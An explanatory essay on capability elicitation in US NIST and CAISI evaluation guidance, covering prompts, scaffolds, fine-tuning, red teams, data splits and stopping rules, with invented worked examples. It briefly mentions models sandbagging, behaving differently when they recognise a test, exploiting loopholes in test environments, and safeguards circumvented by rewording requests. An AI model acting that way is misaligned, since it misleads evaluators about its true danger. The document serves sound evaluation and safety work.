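# Capability elicitation in NIST and CAISI evaluation guidance

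## What capability elicitation is and which US documents address it

Capability elicitation is the work an evaluator does to find out how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model can perform a task. It can include rewording the instructions, writing software around the model, giving it tools, training it further, or letting it run for longer. AI developers, government institutes and outside testing groups do some of this whenever they test a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Testing with too little effort, so that the model scores below what it could achieve, is called under-elicitation, and it can let a dangerous model pass a safety test.

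The US government's public guidance on such testing comes largely from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specializes in measurement, and from a small center within NIST that has had three names in three years. The guidance is voluntary, and most of it is still in draft.

### A score belongs to a setup

A language model takes in text and produces more text. The evaluator chooses nearly everything else about a test. She writes the prompt and may place the model in a scaffold, which is software that lets it act in steps, call tools, keep notes and retry. She may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the kind of task being tested. She sets an inference budget, which is the computation the model may use, counted in tool calls, attempts, time, money or tokens (the units of text, often part of a word, that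 a model reads and writes). These settings and the scoring rules make up the evaluation protocol.

An example with invented numbers shows how much elicitation can matter. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks that software can score, contains 40 computer-security tasks, and the evaluators have judged that a model able to solve 18 of them would be dangerous. They test one model under three setups.

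| Setup | What the evaluator provides | Tasks solved, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | One prompt and one answer per task, no tools | 8 |
| Agent | A scaffold with a command line, notes and retries | 14 |
| Tuned agent | The same scaffold, fine-tuning on similar tasks, ten times the tokens | 19 |

The scores of 8, 14 and 19 out of 40 tasks are all accurate, but only the fine-tuned agent's 19 crosses the danger level. A fine-tuned model is strictly a different model, but the evaluators want to know what somebody could do starting from the released model. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone with modest skill can fine-tune it. If the developer offers the model only as an online service, outsiders can fine-tune it only where the service allows it. Whether the 19 counts therefore depends on who might misuse the model and what access they have.

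Error bars do not help with this. Suppose the evaluators had stopped at the plain setup and treated their 40 tasks as a random sample from a larger pool. The usual 95% interval around 8 solved tasks runs from about 3 to 13. It excludes the danger level of 18, and it also excludes the 14 that the agent setup reached with the same model. The interval covers luck in the choice of tasks and leaves out the effort that went into the setup. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate two quantities that benchmark reports tend to run together: accuracy on the fixed set of tasks, and accuracy on all tasks of that kind. They test 22 leading models on three benchmarks to show how to estimate the second one properly. Better statistics of this sort would sharpen each row of the table above, but they would not move an evaluator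 from one row to the next. (They would also temper the 19. Its own interval runs from about 13 to 25, so the evaluators could not be sure that the tuned agent's true rate lies above the line.)

Many reports leave the setup vague. NIST's CAISI wrote in a post on open questions in measurement science that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured".

The threshold of 18 is also somewhat doubtful. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of guideline AI 800-1, points out that misuse risk depends on more than the model. Harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. The risk also depends on laboratories, materials, motives, existing defenses, and what the attacker could already do with other tools. A score above 18 would therefore be evidence about one part of that chain, and evaluators have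 to justify the threshold separately.

### Understating and overstating

An evaluator can err in two directions. She understates a capability if she stops at the plain setup, or if the model refuses the task and she takes the refusal for inability. (A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.)

An evaluator overstates a model's capability if she tunes her setup on the test itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she rewrites the prompt thirty times, keeps the version that scores best on the 40 tasks, and ends at 19. On 40 fresh tasks of the same kind, the same prompt solves 13. The six-task difference came from wording that happened to suit the original tasks. Evaluators usually guard against this by splitting the tasks into a development set, for tuning prompts and scaffolds, and a test set used only for the final score. The 19 in the table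 is credible only if the fine-tuning and the prompt work used other tasks.

If a benchmark's questions were in the model's training data, a high score may show little more than memorization. In AI 800-1, NIST tells evaluators to avoid such overlap and to measure how much of it there is. Some benchmark developers keep their questions private for this reason. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI developed with NIST's center. Scale's head of policy told the outlet that the company withheld the data because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

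Underestimating a dangerous capability is a more serious error than overestimating it. A false alarm leads to extra testing, a late release or unnecessary safeguards, but a missed capability leads to a release without safeguards, and a developer cannot take back published weights. Attackers also have more time than evaluators. A test may last some weeks, whereas people can keep improving prompts and scaffolds for as long as they have access to the model.

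The order of testing adds to the imbalance. In AI 800-1, NIST suggests that developers begin with inexpensive automated tests that can indicate a lack of dangerous capabilities, and move to more expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or point to a risk. This is a sensible way to spend a budget, but it is more likely to catch overestimates than underestimates. A score that is too high leads to further testing, which has a fair chance of revealing the error. NIST warns that early benchmarks can raise concerns that more realistic testing does not bear out. A score that is too low may end the inquiry, unless someone decides to keep testing a model that has just passed.

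Overstating a model's capabilities can also do harm. A company choosing a model for its accounts department loses more from a score that is too high than from one that is too low, and people stop listening to a laboratory that raises false alarms every few months. The right amount of elicitation effort depends on the decision the score is meant to inform. This matters when reading NIST's documents, because NIST did not write them all for the same decision.

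### The center behind the documents

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST after an executive order on AI in October 2023. The institute wrote both drafts of AI 800-1. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. CAISI tested new models, often in partnership with their developers, and issued further guidance.

According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, an executive order in late September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". CAISI was renamed again, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). For the time being, the order gave "SI" the existing legal definition of AI, so readers can take "SI" in a NIST publication from autumn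 2026 to mean AI.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported that the center's director, Chris Fall, left in July. A November Associated Press story, which ran in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, adds that a previous director lasted only days in April, that the head of NIST is now also acting director, and that the center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The same story, also in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), cites two former officials who say that staff have begun to report informally to a White House office. It also says that the center has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why reports on particular models had stopped appearing. The halt seems to apply to those reports and not to guidance, since the center put its name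 to new guidance in October and November.

### Which documents there are, and what force they have

Four NIST publications are relevant to how hard an evaluator should try to elicit a model's capabilities, or to how to interpret the result, and a fifth came out in late November 2026.

| Document | Date | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Drafts of July 2024 and January 2025 | How developers can identify, measure and reduce the risk of deliberate misuse | Second draft; no final version known |
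| AI 800-2 | Draft of January 2026 | How to run and report automated benchmark tests of language models | First draft; no final version known |
| AI 800-3 | February 2026 | Statistical models for benchmark results | Published report |
| AI 200-2 | Draft of August 2026 | A four-stage method for organizations to design their own tests of AI systems | First draft; comments closed 6 October 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Draft of November 2026 | Evaluating the help that AI gives its users | First draft; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

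AI 800-1 is the oldest of the five and the one most concerned with danger. The first draft was open for comment until 9 September 2024, according to Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*. More than 70 experts responded, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and the institute added appendices on methods of measurement, on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. Comments on this second draft closed on 15 March 2025. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page, last updated in January 2025, still presents the text as a second public draft. Werner, who writes for an audit firm, added a note in March 2026 calling the project active as of August 2025. That is weak evidence that work continues, and NIST does not appear to have finished or withdrawn the document.

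NIST published the draft of AI 800-2 under the CAISI name on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names the technical staff of organizations that test AI systems as the draft's main audience, and lists buyers of AI systems among those who could benefit. So the draft serves people checking whether a product works as well as those checking whether a model is dangerous. It covers only automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write further voluntary guidelines for other kinds of test.

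AI 800-3 is the paper by Keller and colleagues on accuracy and uncertainty. NIST's *New Report* announcement describes it as joint work by CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. It is a finished research report and sets no requirements for developers.

NIST AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is the document least related to capability elicitation. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Under the framework, an organization sets its goals, then assembles a series of "events" that produce data on whatever it wants to measure. The method is for finding out whether a system serves the organization that uses it, which is a separate question from how much a hostile and patient user could get out of the same system.

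The November draft, which NIST opened for comment on the 24th (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026), may matter more. Uplift, FedScoop explains, is the help a model gives users beyond what they already know. Measuring it broadens what counts as the setup, because the user's skill and practice with the model affect the result along with the scaffold and the budget. In October, the center also issued ten practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (summarized in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). These cover AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing and do not address elicitation.

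None of these documents is binding. NIST calls the guidelines in AI 800-1 voluntary, intends AI 800-2 for voluntary adoption, and offers the AI 200-2 method for use "as needed". Voluntary drafts can still have influence. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, does not cover scaffold design in its best-practice guide and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other texts instead. AI 800-2 is a first draft from January, and it is already used as a reference probably as much because there are few alternatives as because of its merits.

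### The 2023 definition

The idea that a model's danger depends partly on what others could make it do predates these drafts. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model with serious potential for harm. NIST AI 800-1 quotes this definition and bases its scope on it. Besides setting criteria for size and breadth of training, the definition covers only models that exhibit, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

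Because the definition mentions modification, a developer cannot determine whether a model meets it by testing only the version it ships. In the invented example, a model that solves 8 tasks in the plain setup could still meet the definition, because further work brings it to 19. Whether it does depends on what counts as "easily" modified. A competent programmer might build the agent scaffold in a few days. Fine-tuning and ten times the tokens cost more, and how much more depends on the model and on who is paying. The definition sets no threshold for money, time or skill.

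President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1. The definition therefore no longer has legal force, though it still appears in the draft, which is unfinished and voluntary. The difficulty with "easily" remains, because anyone who tests a model for dangerous capabilities still has to decide how much effort to put in before believing a low score.

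## How much effort the NIST drafts ask of evaluators

In Practice 4.1 of the second draft of AI 800-1, NIST tells evaluators to "maximize" a model's performance on capability tests by adjusting prompts and scaffolding, by fine-tuning, or by other means. NIST also recommends that, when they interpret the results, evaluators account for any gap between their own effort and resources and those a threat actor could apply. A threat actor is a person or group whose misuse of the model the evaluators are trying to anticipate.

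AI 800-2, the January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, is for a wider range of readers, and the right amount of effort under it depends on how the score will be used.

### From "maximize" to a stopping point

NIST qualifies some of its advice in Practice 4.1, for example by saying that evaluators should "consider" starting with cheap automated tests. It does not qualify the instruction to maximize performance, although it notes elsewhere in the draft that any recommendation may be wrong for some cases.

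Taken alone, the instruction gives an evaluator no point at which to stop, because there is always another prompt to try and Practice 4.1 sets no number of hours, tokens or dollars. The recommendation about the gap supplies something like a stopping point. Once an evaluator has tried everything the threat actor could plausibly try, more effort tells her little about that actor. If she stops earlier, she should give her readers an adjustment for the difference. This is an inference from reading the two recommendations together, and Practice 4.1 has no method for calculating the adjustment.

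A developer's own engineers can also have the advantage over a lone amateur, since they know how they trained the model, can fine-tune it, and have far more computing power. Read literally, the recommendation covers this case too, and a developer could argue that its staff's high score overstates what the amateur could do. That argument is weaker than it looks, because amateurs can use a good scaffold once one skilled person posts it online.

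NIST also recommends comparing test results with what people have done with "proxy models", which are models already in use with capabilities similar to the new one's. It presents this as a way to calibrate controlled tests against the real world, but the comparison can also expose under-elicitation. If users of last year's model got more out of it than evaluators did, the evaluators' method was too weak, and they should expect it to be too weak again. This is one of the few checks on effort that does not depend on the evaluators' opinion of their own work. However, it is possible only after people have used the older model, and only if someone has collected good information about that use.

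Evaluators also have to repeat this effort, because NIST recommends testing during training, after training, and again when somebody builds the model into a product. A prompt that worked well on a partly trained model may work poorly on the finished one, so a low score from settings reused from an earlier round is weak evidence of low capability.

### How the threat profile sets the level

Under Practice 1.2, a developer lists threat profiles before it trains a model. Each profile identifies the threat actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task, and the harm itself. NIST notes that one capability can belong to several profiles. Its example is the automated discovery of software security flaws, which a criminal organization and a nation state might use in different ways.

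The table below fills in those two profiles. The entries are illustrative assumptions, not NIST's.

| | Criminal group | State agency |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Paid accounts on the developer's online service | The same, or stolen weights |
| Skills | A few competent programmers | Security specialists and machine-learning engineers |
| Time | Weeks | Months or years |
| Elicitation that would match | Good prompts, a public scaffold, attempts to get around refusals, a few thousand dollars of tokens | All of that, plus a purpose-built scaffold, fine-tuning and a very large inference budget |

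An evaluator considering only the criminal group can reasonably stop after some weeks of work on prompts and scaffolds. If the list also includes the state agency, the same score would leave most of the question unanswered.

Whether evaluators should assume that a state agency can fine-tune the model depends partly on the developer's security. If the developer can show that the weights are unlikely to be stolen, and its online service does not offer fine-tuning, then the agency probably cannot fine-tune the model and evaluators have less to match. A developer that plans to publish the weights cannot make this argument. NIST asks developers to assess the risk of theft under a separate objective, but that assessment and the capability evaluation depend on each other.

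Profiles can also require very little elicitation. The research lead for DualChem, the chemistry benchmark described earlier, told FedScoop that her team wanted to study how much help a novice gets by "just using" a language model. Ordinary, plainly worded questions are a realistic test for that person. Scale AI ran about 30 models on the benchmark and found them generally about 50% accurate, with the best at roughly 67%. Those figures may be a fair guide to what a novice would get. Another test is needed for a threat actor such as a trained chemist who fine-tunes a model and connects it to the scientific literature.

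The standard is only as good as the threat profile, which is partly guesswork. NIST lists the difficulty of emulating threat actors among its key challenges. An organization may be unable to simulate a malicious actor's time, infrastructure or niche expertise, and a realistic simulation may be too dangerous or unethical to attempt. A developer that wants to release its model soon can also justify a light test, without cheating, by specifying a weak adversary. To partly address this, NIST asks developers to describe how they selected their profiles and why they judged the coverage adequate.

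### Cheap first tests

NIST's staged testing, which runs inexpensive tests before costly ones, depends heavily on elicitation in the first stage. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 models go through this testing and that ten of them are dangerous in the hands of the relevant threat actor.

| | Cheap test, weak elicitation | Cheap test, strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged, of 10 | 6 | 9 |
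| Harmless models flagged, of 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Models sent on to costly testing | 16 | 29 |
| Models cleared | 84 | 71 |
| Dangerous models among those cleared | 4 (4.8%) | 1 (1.4%) |

Before testing, a model picked at random had a 10% chance of being dangerous. The weakly elicited test only halves that chance for the models it clears. The strongly elicited test cuts it to about a seventh of its original value, but requires 13 more rounds of costly testing, most of them on harmless models.

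The table also shows why a developer might be content with the weak version. Skimping in the first stage saves money on both the cheap test and the expensive tests that never take place. A low score looks the same under either column, so an outsider can tell which version produced it only by learning what the evaluators did to try to raise it.

In its advice on red teams, NIST recommends that a stand-in task be at least as easy as the harmful outcome it represents. If a model cannot do the easier task, it presumably cannot do the harder one, so the test is less likely to miss a real danger. But that inference assumes that the model failed because it lacked the ability, and not because the prompt was confusing or because it refused. Before evaluators conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability, they need both an easy enough task and a serious attempt to get the model through it.

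### Red teams

Practice 4.2 applies the same reasoning to red teams, people who play the attacker and try to get past a model's safeguards. NIST is more specific here about closing the gap. Organizations should compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor and, where the team falls short, consider making its job easier, for example by giving it more access to the model or dividing a complex task into pieces.

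The second step is necessary because attackers can put in far more work than a red team. In a hypothetical case, a red team of four people working for three weeks puts in 12 person-weeks, while six attackers working for 50 weeks put in 300, or 25 times as much. Few developers will pay for that much red teaming or delay a release by a year. They can compensate inexpensively by giving the team a version of the model without safeguards or the finished first half of an attack.

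The head start compensates only roughly, and nobody knows how many person-weeks it is worth. If the team fails even with the extra help, that is fairly good evidence that the attackers would struggle too. If the team succeeds, the attackers might still have failed, since they would have had to complete the first half themselves. NIST's approach therefore leans toward false alarms, which is the right direction for a test of this kind.

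NIST also recommends that the team know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and that developers consider waiving terms of service and legal liability so that team members can do their work. It suggests considering every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited online interface to the model's code and weights, and finding the lowest level at which the team reaches its goal. Testing the model with and without safeguards shows whether the team succeeds only when they are off. If so, the case for release rests entirely on the safeguards, which NIST describes as often brittle. A model trained to decline harmful requests will often comply when somebody rewords them.

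In Practice 4.2, NIST recommends choosing red-team members partly for their independence from the developer and their lack of incentives that conflict with the goal, then giving them a measure of success and a reason to reach it. Practice 4.1 has no comparable advice for the people who elicit capabilities, though they face the same conflict, perhaps a worse one. An engineer who spends another week raising a dangerous-capability score creates work for her colleagues and may delay her employer's product. A recommendation about incentives would fit in Practice 4.1 at least as well.

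### Effort and purpose in AI 800-2

The AI 800-2 draft is broader in scope, with sections on defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results, plus a glossary. It starts with the evaluation's purpose because most later choices depend on it.

The fullest guide to what that means for elicitation is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They wrote the guide to complement AI 800-2 and intended it for third-party evaluators, who neither build nor buy the model. It includes three design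 principles for an evaluation protocol, which the network says AI 800-2 guided: comparability, external validity and cost control.

Comparability means that the protocol should allow meaningful comparisons between models, versions or dates. NAAIMES separates the scoring of answers from the process that generates them. Scoring should always use the same criteria and graders, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the grading. Generation is harder, because the right conditions depend on what the evaluators want to know. If they want to know whether a prompt works better with one model than with another, they should hold the prompt and settings fixed. If they want to know what each model is capable of, they need to find the conditions under which each does its best, which may differ between models. A prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what the model could do with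 a better one.

Tuning the settings for each model can also make a comparison unfair. If an evaluator spends three days on prompts for one model and an hour on prompts for its rival, the scores reflect her effort as well as the models. A sensible remedy is to hold the effort constant instead of the settings, giving each model the same number of prompt revisions and the same token budget for tuning. NAAIMES does not prescribe this, but it does call for evaluators to record every revision, which would let a reader spot an imbalance.

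External validity is the degree to which test conditions match the conditions of use. NAAIMES gives the example of a customer-service application, where the prompts, style of interaction and task difficulty should resemble what customers will bring. In a misuse test the user is an attacker, so the test should match an attacker's tools, patience and budget, which is close to the standard in AI 800-1. The two drafts are therefore easier to reconcile than their wording suggests. An evaluator who follows AI 800-2 to measure misuse risk should end up putting in close to the effort that "maximize" implies, while one who is comparing office assistants has no reason to go that far.

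To control costs, evaluators balance thoroughness against expense, for instance by choosing how many test items to include and how often to repeat each one. NAAIMES leaves open whether a version of an evaluation that uses less computation still counts as good practice. This matters more for elicitation than for most other parts of a test, because an evaluator short of money can cut back on tuning without anyone being able to tell from the final score.

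The drafts also differ in vocabulary. According to NAAIMES, AI 800-2 uses "performance optimization" for what others call capability elicitation. The network defines elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a trained model's abilities to measure them at a level relevant to the objective, and its glossary adds that this does not always mean looking for the upper bound. "Relevant" is more flexible than "maximize". It suits a document with many kinds of reader, but it also gives an evaluator in a hurry more room to decide she has done enough.

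### The network's procedure for elicitation experiments

NAAIMES treats elicitation as an experiment. The evaluator changes one part of the protocol, observes the effect, and decides whether to keep the change. She might reword an ambiguous instruction, adjust the format to suit the model, or raise the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. She can revise prompts by hand or have another language model propose revisions. She should record what she changed, why, and how it affected the results, including settings she tried and dropped.

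Most of the procedure's value lies in how it divides the data. Where possible, evaluators should split the test items into three separate groups:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out by hand and reading the model's answers closely.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for working on prompts and settings. This is the development set.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is finished. This is the test set.

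NAAIMES considers tuning on the same items that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

The percentages can leave too few tasks for the final score when a benchmark is small. Take the invented 40-task security benchmark from the previous section, where the danger level was 18 solved tasks, or 45%. A split along these lines gives 3 exploratory tasks, 28 for tuning and 9 for the final score. If the tuned model solves 4 of the 9, its measured rate is 44%, with a usual 95% interval of roughly 15% to 75%. That estimate is not biased by tuning, but it is too imprecise to show whether the model is dangerous. On a benchmark of 600 questions, a 20% test set has 120 items, and the interval around a score of 50% is about nine points either way. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory and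 tuning sets is usually what matters. An evaluator with only 40 tasks would do better to tune on similar tasks from elsewhere and keep all 40 for the final score.

Some of the settings that affect results are easy to overlook. One is temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Answers can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero. Results can also depend on the provider, because different providers may serve the same underlying model with different limits on input length, or store its weights at lower precision to save money, which can reduce its capability. Evaluators should also record whether the model's safeguards were on and justify the choice. If they tried to get around the safeguards, they should describe the methods and the effect.

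NAAIMES suggests running a few exploratory items first and comparing the results with scores published by the developer or others. A large discrepancy calls for investigation. The comparison takes little effort and can catch a broken setup that lowers scores. Matching scores don't guarantee good elicitation, since the developer may have elicited the model just as weakly.

Evaluators can catch other problems by reading transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. A model may have misread the instructions, given a correct answer in the wrong format, or refused so subtly that the software scored the refusal as a wrong answer, all of which make it look less able than it is. It can also look more able than it is if it found the answers online or exploited a loophole in the test environment. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, an effect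 of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators should report any mention of this in the model's output, although a model that does not mention it may still have noticed.

The guide omits three things that are important for misuse testing. Its elicitation advice covers prompts, model settings and scoring, but not fine-tuning. It leaves most agent-specific guidance to other texts, including an example protocol from METR, a research organization that measures how AI systems handle long tasks. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it has no equivalent of the recommendation in AI 800-1 to account for the gap between evaluators and attackers. An evaluator could follow the guide carefully and still not know how far her score falls below what a determined group could reach. The network did not write the guide only for misuse testing, and anyone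 who uses it to test for dangerous capabilities also needs AI 800-1.

### One model, two tests

Suppose an insurance company is choosing between model A and model B to find security flaws in its own code, and the developer of model A wants to know whether a criminal group could use it to break into networks. Both evaluations use the same 40 tasks. The settings below follow from applying the principles of comparability and external validity to the purchase, and the threat-actor standard of AI 800-1 to the misuse test.

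| Setting | Purchasing decision | Misuse test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The ones the company's staff would use, with equal tuning for each model if they would tune them | Tuned for model A on separate tasks until the gains stop |
| Scaffold | The vendor's product | The best the group could build or download |
| Safeguards | On, as customers receive them | Off, or with serious attempts to get around them |
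| Fine-tuning | None, unless the company plans to do it | Included if the group could get access to it |
| Attempts per task | One | Ten |
| Score | Average success | Tasks solved at least once |

The last two rows can change the answer by themselves. Suppose model A, with the same prompt and scaffold throughout, always solves 8 of the tasks, has a one-in-five chance of solving each of another 12 on any attempt, and never solves the remaining 20. With one attempt per task, it solves 8 + 12 × 0.2, or about 10 tasks, on average. With ten attempts, its chance of solving each of the 12 uncertain tasks at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so the average rises to 8 + 12 × 0.89, which is nearly 19 and above the danger level.

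Model B is steadier: it solves the same 13 tasks every time and never solves the others, so it scores 13 with one attempt or with ten. The insurance company should prefer model B because it finds more flaws on an ordinary day, but people worried about break-ins should worry more about model A. Both tests are free of errors, but one result can't substitute for the other. If the developer offered the company's score of 10 as evidence that model A is safe, that would be misleading, even though the score came from a careful evaluation of the same model on the same tasks.

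Allowing ten attempts gives a fair measure of danger only if the attacker can tell which one worked. This is usually obvious with a break-in. With a recipe for a toxic chemical, the attacker may have to test ten products to find out, and each test uses up materials and risks drawing attention. So the number of attempts should also be based on the threat profile.

### Objections

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University objected to the emphasis on accuracy. Drawing on their own research into the reliability of AI agents, they argued that evaluators should measure reliability as well as performance. For purchasing decisions, the example above supports their argument, because a company that relies on model A for having solved nearly half the tasks will usually be disappointed.

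The objection is less decisive for misuse, where an attacker may need only one success, but it still applies because harm usually takes a chain of tasks and unreliability compounds along the chain. If an attack has six steps and the model succeeds at each with a probability of 70%, it completes the whole chain in about 12% of tries. An attacker who can repeat failed steps does much better, unless each failure uses up his materials or alerts his target. Reliability therefore belongs in a misuse evaluation when the steps are hard to repeat. Consistent with the Princeton comment, NAAIMES argues that elicitation remains important in tests of typical or reliable performance, because testing a badly configured model also gives a false picture of its everyday behavior.

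In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the Box Commons notes that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting. It wants NIST to address evaluation for certification and to acknowledge readers without technical training. This matters for elicitation because a score that is sound for one purpose can easily be used for another, and an underwriter who sees "10 of 40" will probably not ask how many attempts the model had. If effort is to depend on purpose, as it does under AI 800-2, evaluators have to report the purpose with the score.

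Another objection is that the practices ask for more than the science can yet support. NIST concedes much of this in AI 800-1. It says that approaches to managing misuse risk are still new, that good methods for evaluating capabilities are still changing, and that in some cases the practices may help a developer move toward an objective without fully achieving it. It also admits that some developers lack access to the expertise needed to judge a chemical or biological risk. In response, Practice 4.1 asks evaluators to account for the immaturity of the methods and to update their evaluations as the science improves.

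Evaluators who do not know how much capability their methods miss have less reason to trust a reassuringly low score and more reason to keep trying to elicit that capability. A developer that follows an unreliable procedure may still come away with false confidence, so one could argue that NIST should wait for better methods. But the immaturity of the field is a stronger argument against setting fixed numbers, such as a minimum count of prompt revisions, and Practice 4.1 sets none.

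NIST accepts that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources. This is reasonable for many of its recommendations, but it doesn't suit the threat-actor standard, because attackers' resources don't depend on the developer's size. A ten-person company that releases a capable model faces the same criminal groups as a large laboratory, with far less money to find out what they could do. Under Practice 4.1, the company should account for a larger gap between its test results and what attackers could achieve, which may mean treating a moderately low score as inconclusive. Small companies are also likely to find that conclusion the hardest to accept, since they cannot afford the tests that would settle the matter.

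NIST has not yet addressed any of these issues in a revised text. Its questions to the public about AI 800-2 overlapped with some of them. NIST asked which practices were emerging and which were established, and when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation. It does not plan to publish the comments it received.

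## Prompts, scaffolds and tools

In the main text of AI 800-1, NIST tells evaluators to maximize performance but says little about how. It describes the method in a few short paragraphs of the appendix on cyber misuse, mostly with capture-the-flag tests in mind. In these tests, a model searches a vulnerable computer system for a hidden string, the flag, and passes if it submits the flag within a set number of messages.

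NIST suggests that evaluators first collect a development set of tasks that resemble the test tasks but are separate from them. They try different prompts and scaffolds on this set and read the transcripts to find out why attempts failed. They install tools that the model tried to use but didn't have, and list the available tools in its opening prompt. They then run the test set with the scaffold that scored best. NIST presents these steps as things organizations "can" or "may" do, and does not say how many development tasks are enough or when to stop tuning.

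### Separate tasks for tuning

Rewriting a prompt many times on the same tasks inflates the score, as an earlier example showed. Merely choosing among scaffolds does so too, even if nobody rewrites anything. Suppose an evaluator has eight scaffolds, and the model would solve 40% of all tasks of this kind with any of them. She tries each scaffold on 10 development tasks. Luck spreads the scores out, and the best of the eight will solve 6.2 tasks on average, or 62%. With 100 development tasks, the best would average about 47%. (This treats the eight scores as independent. In practice some tasks are easy under any scaffold, so the inflation would be smaller.)

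If the evaluator reported the winning scaffold's development score, she would overstate the model's ability by 22 points with 10 tasks and by 7 points with 100. A separate test set removes that error, because the scaffold's luck on the development tasks doesn't carry over to tasks that weren't used to choose it.

Too few development tasks can also lower the final score. Suppose an evaluator has two scaffolds, and the model solves 55% of tasks with one and 40% with the other. The worse scaffold scores higher about 18% of the time on 10 development tasks, and about 1% of the time on 100. If she picks the worse one, her test score will be accurate for that scaffold, at around 40%, but the model could have reached 55% with the other. The test set can't reveal the mistake, because she runs only the chosen scaffold on it. One remedy is to run the two or three best scaffolds on the test set and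 report every result. METR's guidelines (2024), which NIST cites for the development-set method, go further and let evaluators run several versions and take the highest score. This inflates the score slightly, which is tolerable in a misuse test.

### Reading the transcripts

METR's guidelines cover what to do with a failed attempt in much more detail than NIST's appendix does. They sort failures by how hard they would be to fix.

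| Kind of failure | Examples | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses, or gives up with most of its tokens unspent | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the attempt as a success |
| Tradeoff: a fix that helps here may hurt elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix the main ones without tailoring the fix to these tasks | Leave it, unless the evaluators decided earlier to patch this kind |
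| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a technical concept | Make a good-faith attempt to fix it | Leave it |

METR wants the final score to represent what people could plausibly get from the model with moderate further work, without evaluators having to do all of that work. A score that counts easily fixed failures as inability would be too low, because attackers will find the fixes.

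This loosens the rule that evaluators run the test set once and report the result. If a crash cut a test attempt short, they may fix the fault and rerun the task, but they may not improve the scaffold because the model reasoned badly about a test problem. Telling these cases apart takes judgment, and evaluators may have reasons to prefer one answer. METR therefore asks for a written explanation of every failed test run, which a third party can check against the transcripts. It also treats a drop in score after evaluators remove or rerun attempts as evidence of manipulation, since repairs should raise the score.

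Unlike Practice 4.1, METR's guidelines include a stopping point. Evaluators may stop tuning once they have fixed all the spurious failures and have either dealt with every major kind of failure or dealt with the five biggest causes and found new ones taking their place. This rule depends on the model's remaining failures, not the attacker's resources, so a patient state agency could still elicit more from the model. METR calls its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", and at the time of writing it had not run a full evaluation this way.

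The work is slow, partly because there is so much text to review. According to METR's *autonomy evals guide*, a small team with experience of such evaluations could hopefully do this much elicitation within a month, and finding and correcting failures at test time may take a lot of labor. The UK AI Security Institute generates thousands of transcripts, according to its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), and few teams could read that many closely. NIST says that software to help review transcripts is still in development.

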